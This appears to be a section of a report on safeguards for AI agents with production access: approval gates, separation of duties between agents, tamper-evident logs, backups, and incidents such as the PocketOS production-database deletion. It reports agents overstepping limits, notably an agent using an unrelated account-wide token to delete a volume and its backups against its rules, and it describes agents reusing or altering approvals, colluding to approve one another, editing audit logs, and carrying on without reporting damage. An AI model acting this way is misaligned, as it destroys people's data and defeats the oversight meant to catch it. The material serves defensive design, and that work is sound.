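Two of the four defects found with Jing's benchmark were in the approvals. An approval originally covered a description of the intended action but not the file that would carry it out, so the agent could change the file after a person had given approval. The corrected gate records a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of the file. The gate and the executor both recalculate the digest before anything runs, and changing a single character of the file gives a different result. Two of seven altered files deleted a decoy before the correction, and none of the seven ran after it.

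A later version let the agent reuse an approval. Making each approval valid only once raised the proportion of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8 to 100 per cent. The executor now records each use itself, so a fault elsewhere can't leave a used approval valid. Jing found both defects through tests that ran the files and presented used approvals, not by reviewing the design.

Suppose an employee at the booking company approves a script that deletes bookings more than three years old. If the approval doesn't cover the script's exact bytes, the agent could change three years to three months. If the approval can be reused, the agent could run the script every night, deleting bookings that weren't three years old when the employee approved it. Which bookings the script deletes depends on when it runs, so the approval should also expire quickly and, ideally, cover a list of the affected bookings.

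Even with single-use tokens, an agent can repeat an approved action if the system will issue another token for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes counting uses of the approved action across all tokens issued for it.

Widely used software often lacks these properties. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten frameworks for building agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms that could be tested for whether an approval covers the exact action, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In five, a used approval worked again after someone restored an earlier saved state of the agent's run. The paper notes that these are the default mechanisms and that a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

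An approver also has to see what the approval covers. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of attacks when they read the agent's own description of each action, and 98 per cent when a separate program produced the description from the tool call. With the program's descriptions, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. When trusted code wrote the description, moving the approval to a second device brought no measurable improvement. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how employees would perform. But they suggest that an approval isn't a separate safeguard if the approver relies on the agent's own description.

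### Agents that approve one another

Separation of duties works among people by preventing anyone from both proposing and approving a sensitive action. Jing cites an industry analysis that points out that agents can get around this by sending requests through one another, but Jing did not include cooperation between agents in the experiment.

The booking company might add a second agent to approve the maintenance agent's changes. If both agents share a login, the maintenance agent may be able to give the approval itself. If they have separate logins but the maintenance agent can send the reviewer instructions, it may be able to persuade the reviewer to approve. Adding a third agent doesn't necessarily help, since the three could approve one another's requests with no decision from outside the group. The company can check for this by extending its permission diagram, drawing an arrow from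 each agent to every approval it can obtain from another. An approval is independent only if no group of agents can produce it without outside help.

Even honest reviewers may rely on the same false information. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from a two-week exercise in which two agents correctly distrusted an email purportedly from their owner. To check, they asked whoever was using the owner's chat account to confirm that they were the owner, though that account might have been compromised.

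Agents can also share blind spots. Ghanem lists what two automated roles may have in common, including training data, the base model, the vendor, and the tools and prompts around the model. Using a different vendor removes only part of this overlap, because vendors train on much of the same public material. As a test, Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A result of 1 suggests independence, and a higher result means the reviewer is worse at catching the builder's mistakes than the planted ones. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this ratio across agents that write, defend and test the same software.

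For the booking company, a reviewing agent is useful for ordinary code fixes if it has its own login, takes no messages from the maintenance agent, and reads the actual change rather than a summary. A person should still approve production deletions.

### Logs the agent can write to

If the agent can edit the log that an auditor depends on, one action could cause harm and remove the evidence, so the audit would fail along with whatever safeguard let the harm through.

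The six cyber agencies advise denying agents write access to logs. A company can also make tampering detectable with a hash chain, in which each record includes a digest of the previous one, so changing an old record breaks the chain from that point on. In Commey's system, the program that carries out the agent's requests signs each record and writes it before the action takes effect. An outsider can then detect an altered record, and a deleted one if somebody has kept a later digest elsewhere. The agent must not be able to read the signing key, because it could use the key to write a false chain.

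Logs can also lose records by accident. In Jing's system, two programs writing at once lost 9.66 per cent of the records and eight lost 31.32 per cent, with no error message. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses in further tests, though each write took about four and a half times as long. A company with several agents should compare the number of changes in its database with the number in its log, because a gap may mean tampering or an ordinary fault.

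### Finding shared dependencies

To find common causes before one of them does any damage, the company can extend its list of each layer's logins, settings and services. It should start from one kind of harm, such as an unwanted deletion of production bookings, and include every layer that should prevent, detect or stop it. For each layer, it then writes down:

1. the credential that can change or disable it
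2. the person who administers it
3. the cloud account it runs in
4. the host kernel it relies on
5. the place where its settings are stored
6. the person who approves its exceptions or answers its alerts

If an entry appears more than once, the company crosses out every layer that depends on it and checks which layers remain. It should also check what each entry directly depends on, for example by asking who can reset the administrator's password.

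Suppose the company relies on the limits of the agent's database role, harness rules, a sandbox, an approval app, a stop mechanism and an action log, and that an employee called Sam set up all six. The audit might find this:

| Dependency | Entry that appears more than once | Layers that fail together | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Sam's sign-in | All six | Put the log and the stop mechanism under a separate login that Sam doesn't hold |
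| Administrator | Sam | All six, if Sam has misunderstood how a right works | Have a colleague check the database role and the approval app |
| Account | The production cloud account | Database role, log, stop mechanism | Move the log and the stop mechanism to another account |
| Host kernel | The agent's server | Harness rules, sandbox | Run the rule check on a different machine |
| Settings store | The main repository | Database role, harness rules, sandbox | Use a repository that the agent can't write to |
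| Approver | The employee on call | Approval app, stop mechanism | Send the log's alerts to a second person |

A shared sign-in is the most important thing to check for, because it can make separate safeguards fail together. Moving the log to another account won't protect it if the same sign-in opens both accounts. Backups need the same check, because a credential with write access to both the data and its backups can destroy both.

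The audit finds components that safeguards share, but two model judges might share nothing in any of the six columns and still miss the same deletions, as in Yang's data. To find such overlaps, the company could prepare 50 wrong deletions on staging and record which layers miss each one. If two layers each miss 5 of the 50 and their misses are independent, they will usually have one miss in common or none. Three or more shared misses would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests. Fifty cases are too few to reveal a slight overlap but should be enough to reveal one as large as that between the two models.

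The company can also remove one layer at a time and repeat the whole set of tests. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) does this for 16 checks in software that connects agents to tools, using a disposable copy each time and rerunning both the legitimate tasks and the attacks. If removing a layer changes nothing, a later check may have caught the attack, or the removed layer may never have done anything. The company can find out which by switching off the later check as well, again on a copy.

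## Whether a wrong change can be undone

Removing safeguards one at a time is safe on a disposable copy, because staff can discard whatever breaks. If a company could restore production as easily, it could accept weaker prevention there too. Let m be the number of wrong changes a year, s the share that staff can undo, c the cost of undoing one and L the cost of a permanent loss. The expected yearly cost is

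m × [s × c + (1 − s) × L].

In an invented example, agents make two wrong changes a year, and each costs $500 if staff can undo it and $200,000 if they can't. The expected annual cost is $40,900 if staff can undo 90 per cent of wrong changes and $4,990 if they can undo 99 per cent. To save as much, better prevention would have to cut the number of wrong changes by a factor of about eight.

Being able to undo a wrong change helps anyone who relies on the model's judgement, since that judgement sometimes fails. It also gives an engineer time to find a misconfigured role before it causes serious damage, and it weakens the case against standing write access. Those who favour independent layers of protection would count recovery as a layer, but only if the agent can't destroy the backups along with the data.

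### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task on staging, it ran into a credential mismatch, then found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, but it had permissions over the whole account at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS. The agent used the token to send a single request to delete a volume, the virtual disk that held the production database. Railway's API carried out the request immediately. The deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's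 account, and also erased the volume's backups.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By the time he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data. Crane doesn't say how long the outage lasted.

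Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case it loses hardware or a data centre, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The old deletion route had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway recovered the data from.

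A customer could not have counted on this outcome. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API and asked whether Railway had its own snapshot or backup. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and mentioned no other copy.

### What is documented and what the agent explained later

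| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One authenticated request deleted the production volume | Crane and Railway agree |
| The token was stored on the user's machine and had account-wide rights | Crane and Railway agree |
| The agent was working on staging, and the token was meant for managing web addresses | Crane's account |
| The agent deleted the volume to fix the credential mismatch | Crane's interpretation, which Railway broadly accepts |
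| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's own explanation, after the event |

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but as in the Replit case, an agent's account of itself is weak evidence of the cause. The explanation fits the events, as would others. The token's rights and the missing delay are enough to explain why the deletion succeeded.

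Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full rights. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, and Railway's *Public API* lists them. An account token can do anything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment, such as staging, in one project. Outside applications can also get whatever permissions a user grants them. So Crane could have chosen a token limited to staging, which would not have reached the production volume. But he is right that none of the three types of token customers create in the dashboard is limited to particular operations. A project token made to manage production web addresses could apparently also have deleted the production volume.

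### Railway's delay on deletions

Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes eight months before the incident. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, described the design. When someone deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway checked that the user was an administrator and asked for a second proof of identity if the account had one set up. It then scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators, who could cancel it. But the code deleted a volume immediately unless the caller requested a delay, and deletions through the API had no delay. Railway had built the safeguard into the dashboard, which people normally used, so it did not apply to an agent deleting volumes through the API. Anderson's condition that every access must go through the check also applies to recovery.

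Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also began delaying the deletion of the volume's backups (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). Customers can't shorten the delay themselves, according to a reply in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, so an agent with a customer's token can't finish the deletion early.

Someone still has to notice the deletion in time to undo it. Railway freezes the volume during the delay, and it can be restored through a link emailed to the workspace's administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). A delay that starts at five on Friday afternoon ends at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. In August, a customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API's success message didn't mention the delay. The customer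 had seen the volume still listed, assumed the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

Railway has changed less about its tokens. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how the dashboard presents the choice, and recommended that AI tools use a separate connection with short-lived tokens limited to the workspaces and projects a user selects. Railway had released this connection a week before the incident, according to its *Changelog*. In August, a reply to dimau in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* confirmed that Railway still had no read-only tokens. *Add expiration for tokens*, a four-year-old request, was still marked as planned. So a stray account token could still be used to take a customer's database offline, although the customer would now have two days to restore it.

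### Who can switch off each kind of recovery

How well delayed deletion protects data depends on who can end the delay. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days, much longer than Railway does, but users can empty it immediately. The storage company NetApp keeps deleted volumes for at least 12 hours by default, in a queue that administrators can manage through typed commands. Other services have no delay. For instance, Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deletion through its API can't be undone.

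A delay on deleting volumes doesn't help when the agent deletes rows inside a volume, which is the more likely accident for the booking company. The company could replace the agent's permission to delete bookings with permission to mark them as deleted, and have a separate job remove marked bookings after 30 days. The live service would ignore marked bookings, so the agent could still clear old records. Until the job removes a wrongly marked booking, staff could restore it by removing the mark. The agent must not be able to change the job or the dates it relies on.

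A snapshot records the state of a volume at one moment, usually by storing only the parts that have changed since the previous snapshot. This saves time and storage, but snapshots often depend on the same storage as the original. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The guide *Manage Volumes with the Public API* shows that the API can also delete individual backups. The API can lock a backup, but the guide describes the lock only as preventing expiry, so a customer shouldn't assume that it prevents deletion.

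Backups kept in a separate account with its own administrator survive even if every production credential is compromised. The backup account should fetch the copies itself, using a credential that can only read production. Production then doesn't need a credential for the backup account, so the agent can't find one there. If the same employee administers both accounts with one login, a single failure could still destroy both production and the backups.

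Some storage services can block the deletion of a file until a set date. In the strict form of this lock, not even the account's top administrator can bring the date forward. A looser form lets an administrator with a special permission override it. The booking company's "keep" label is weaker than either, because anyone who can change the label or the organisation's policy can remove the protection. With a strict lock, however, the company must pay to store mistaken copies until the lock expires, and a customer's erased details will remain in the locked backups until then.

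| Mechanism | Who can switch it off, and how | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | On Railway, no customer during the 48 hours; elsewhere, anyone allowed to empty the trash, often through a dashboard or API | Changes inside a volume that still exists |
| Snapshots | Anyone who may delete the snapshots or their volume, through the control plane or API | Loss of the storage they depend on |
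| Backups under a separate account | That account's administrator, through its own control plane; production staff can still block new copies by cutting off access | Changes since the last copy |
| Storage locked until a set date | Nobody, in the strict form; a specially authorised administrator, through the storage service's control plane or API, in the looser form | Anything the backup job copied wrongly or failed to copy |

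### Two backup schedules compared

Suppose the booking company takes 20 bookings an hour, day and night, and copies its database at two every morning. At three in the afternoon, the agent deletes the database, and the deletion takes effect immediately. With only the nightly copy, the company loses 13 hours of changes, including 260 bookings. If it also sends the database's log of changes to the backup account every five minutes, staff can restore the nightly copy and replay the log up to a chosen moment, which engineers call point-in-time recovery. Railway added point-in-time recovery for one type of database, Postgres, three weeks after the PocketOS deletion.

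The restoration times below are assumptions:

| | Nightly copy only | Nightly copy and log every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lost | 13 hours | At most 5 minutes |
| Bookings lost | 260 | About 2 at most |
| Noticing the loss and deciding what to do | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Restoring the copy | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Replaying the log | None | 1 hour |
| Checking the result | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
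| Time offline | 3.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Bookings not taken while offline | 70 | 90 |

The second schedule keeps the service offline for an extra hour but saves nearly all the existing bookings. Rebuilding 260 bookings by hand, at ten minutes each, would take staff about 43 hours. If deletions happened at random times, the nightly schedule would lose an average of 12 hours of changes, or 240 bookings, and 480 bookings at worst. The company can find out how long a restoration really takes only by practising on a separate copy.

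If the agent deletes only some of the bookings, restoring the whole database may do more harm than the deletion. Suppose staff discover at 10 a.m. that 312 bookings are missing. Returning the database to its state at 3 p.m. the day before would recover them but erase about 380 bookings made in the 19 hours since. Staff should instead restore that earlier state to a second database and copy the missing rows from it.

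Backups also have to last until someone discovers the error. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent garbled the guest numbers and nobody noticed for ten days, every remaining daily backup would contain the error. A customer who had also chosen weekly backups would still have a clean copy, though it would be at least ten days old.

### Holding changes before they take effect

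Another approach is to keep a change separate from the real data until somebody accepts it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does this for coding agents (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

In a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to repair. Permanent losses are probably overrepresented, since people have little reason to report a file they recovered in a few seconds. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A company therefore can't rely on its agent to raise the alarm before a delayed deletion becomes permanent.

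YoloFS lets the agent work on files as usual but stores its changes separately, leaving the originals untouched until the user commits the changes. The agent can see what each command did to the files and return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS also prompts the user about sensitive access as it comes up, so nobody has to write a complete set of rules beforehand.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them back so that the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they needed less input from the user with it.

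Eleven tasks are too few to give a reliable rate of self-correction. The more useful result is that the original files survived even when the agent missed the problem. That protection ends when the user commits the changes, so a user who accepts everything unread will still lose files. But reviewing the actual changes once, at the end, should be easier than approving dozens of commands whose effects are unclear.

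YoloFS covers only files. It would not have held back the request that deleted the PocketOS volume, because the deletion happened on Railway's systems. The booking company could get a similar benefit for its database by testing each reviewed migration on a recent copy of production instead of on staging.

### Two later losses

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped the database behind a developer's website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes the case, based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands unsupervised. The agent used a migration tool that empties a scratch copy of the database before using it, but gave the tool the production database instead. This reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The agent then stopped and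 reported what it had done.

The account is detailed and the mistake is plausible, but Antipov cites no confirmation from Anthropic or the database's host. It was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources. The case is reasonable evidence that a newer model can still confuse production with a test copy, but not of how often this happens.

The role of AI is much less certain in a Swedish case from October. The production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show The Challenge, and the broadcaster TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the edit. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it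 knew nothing about an AI agent, and its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own. After an inquiry, TV4 blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff and not AI. It has kept the details of the inquiry private (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*), so outsiders can't determine whether an agent deleted the edit.

So this case shouldn't be counted as a confirmed deletion by an agent. It is better evidence that backups can fail, because TV4 acknowledged that Mastiff's did. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to redo several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, which cites Aftonbladet. A practice restore might have exposed the fault before the edit was lost.

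### What no backup restores

A backup restores a company's own records but can't reverse what has happened outside them. After Crane restored the three-month-old database, his newest customers were missing from it, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected fixing the mismatches to take weeks. Railway later recovered the data, but the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday working without it.

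Suppose the booking company's agent cancels 312 bookings by mistake, refunds the payments and emails the customers. Staff can restore the bookings within hours, but they can't withdraw the emails, and some customers will already have booked elsewhere. To recover the refunds, the company would have to charge the customers again, which would probably require their consent. If the agent also sent the customers' addresses to the wrong recipient, restoring a backup wouldn't make them private again. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it.

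Restoring the database from a backup can cause automatic jobs to resend reminders or charge cards again, because the restored copy has no record of anything sent or charged since the backup. Staff should pause these jobs before restoring and compare the database with the payment company's records before restarting them.

A company can undo almost none of the harm from a wrong payment, message or disclosure, so it has to prevent mistakes or limit the harm each one does. It could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, cap the total refunds the agent can make in a day, and block the agent's role from exporting customer data in bulk. The payment and email services should enforce the refund cap and the email delay, using logins the agent doesn't have.
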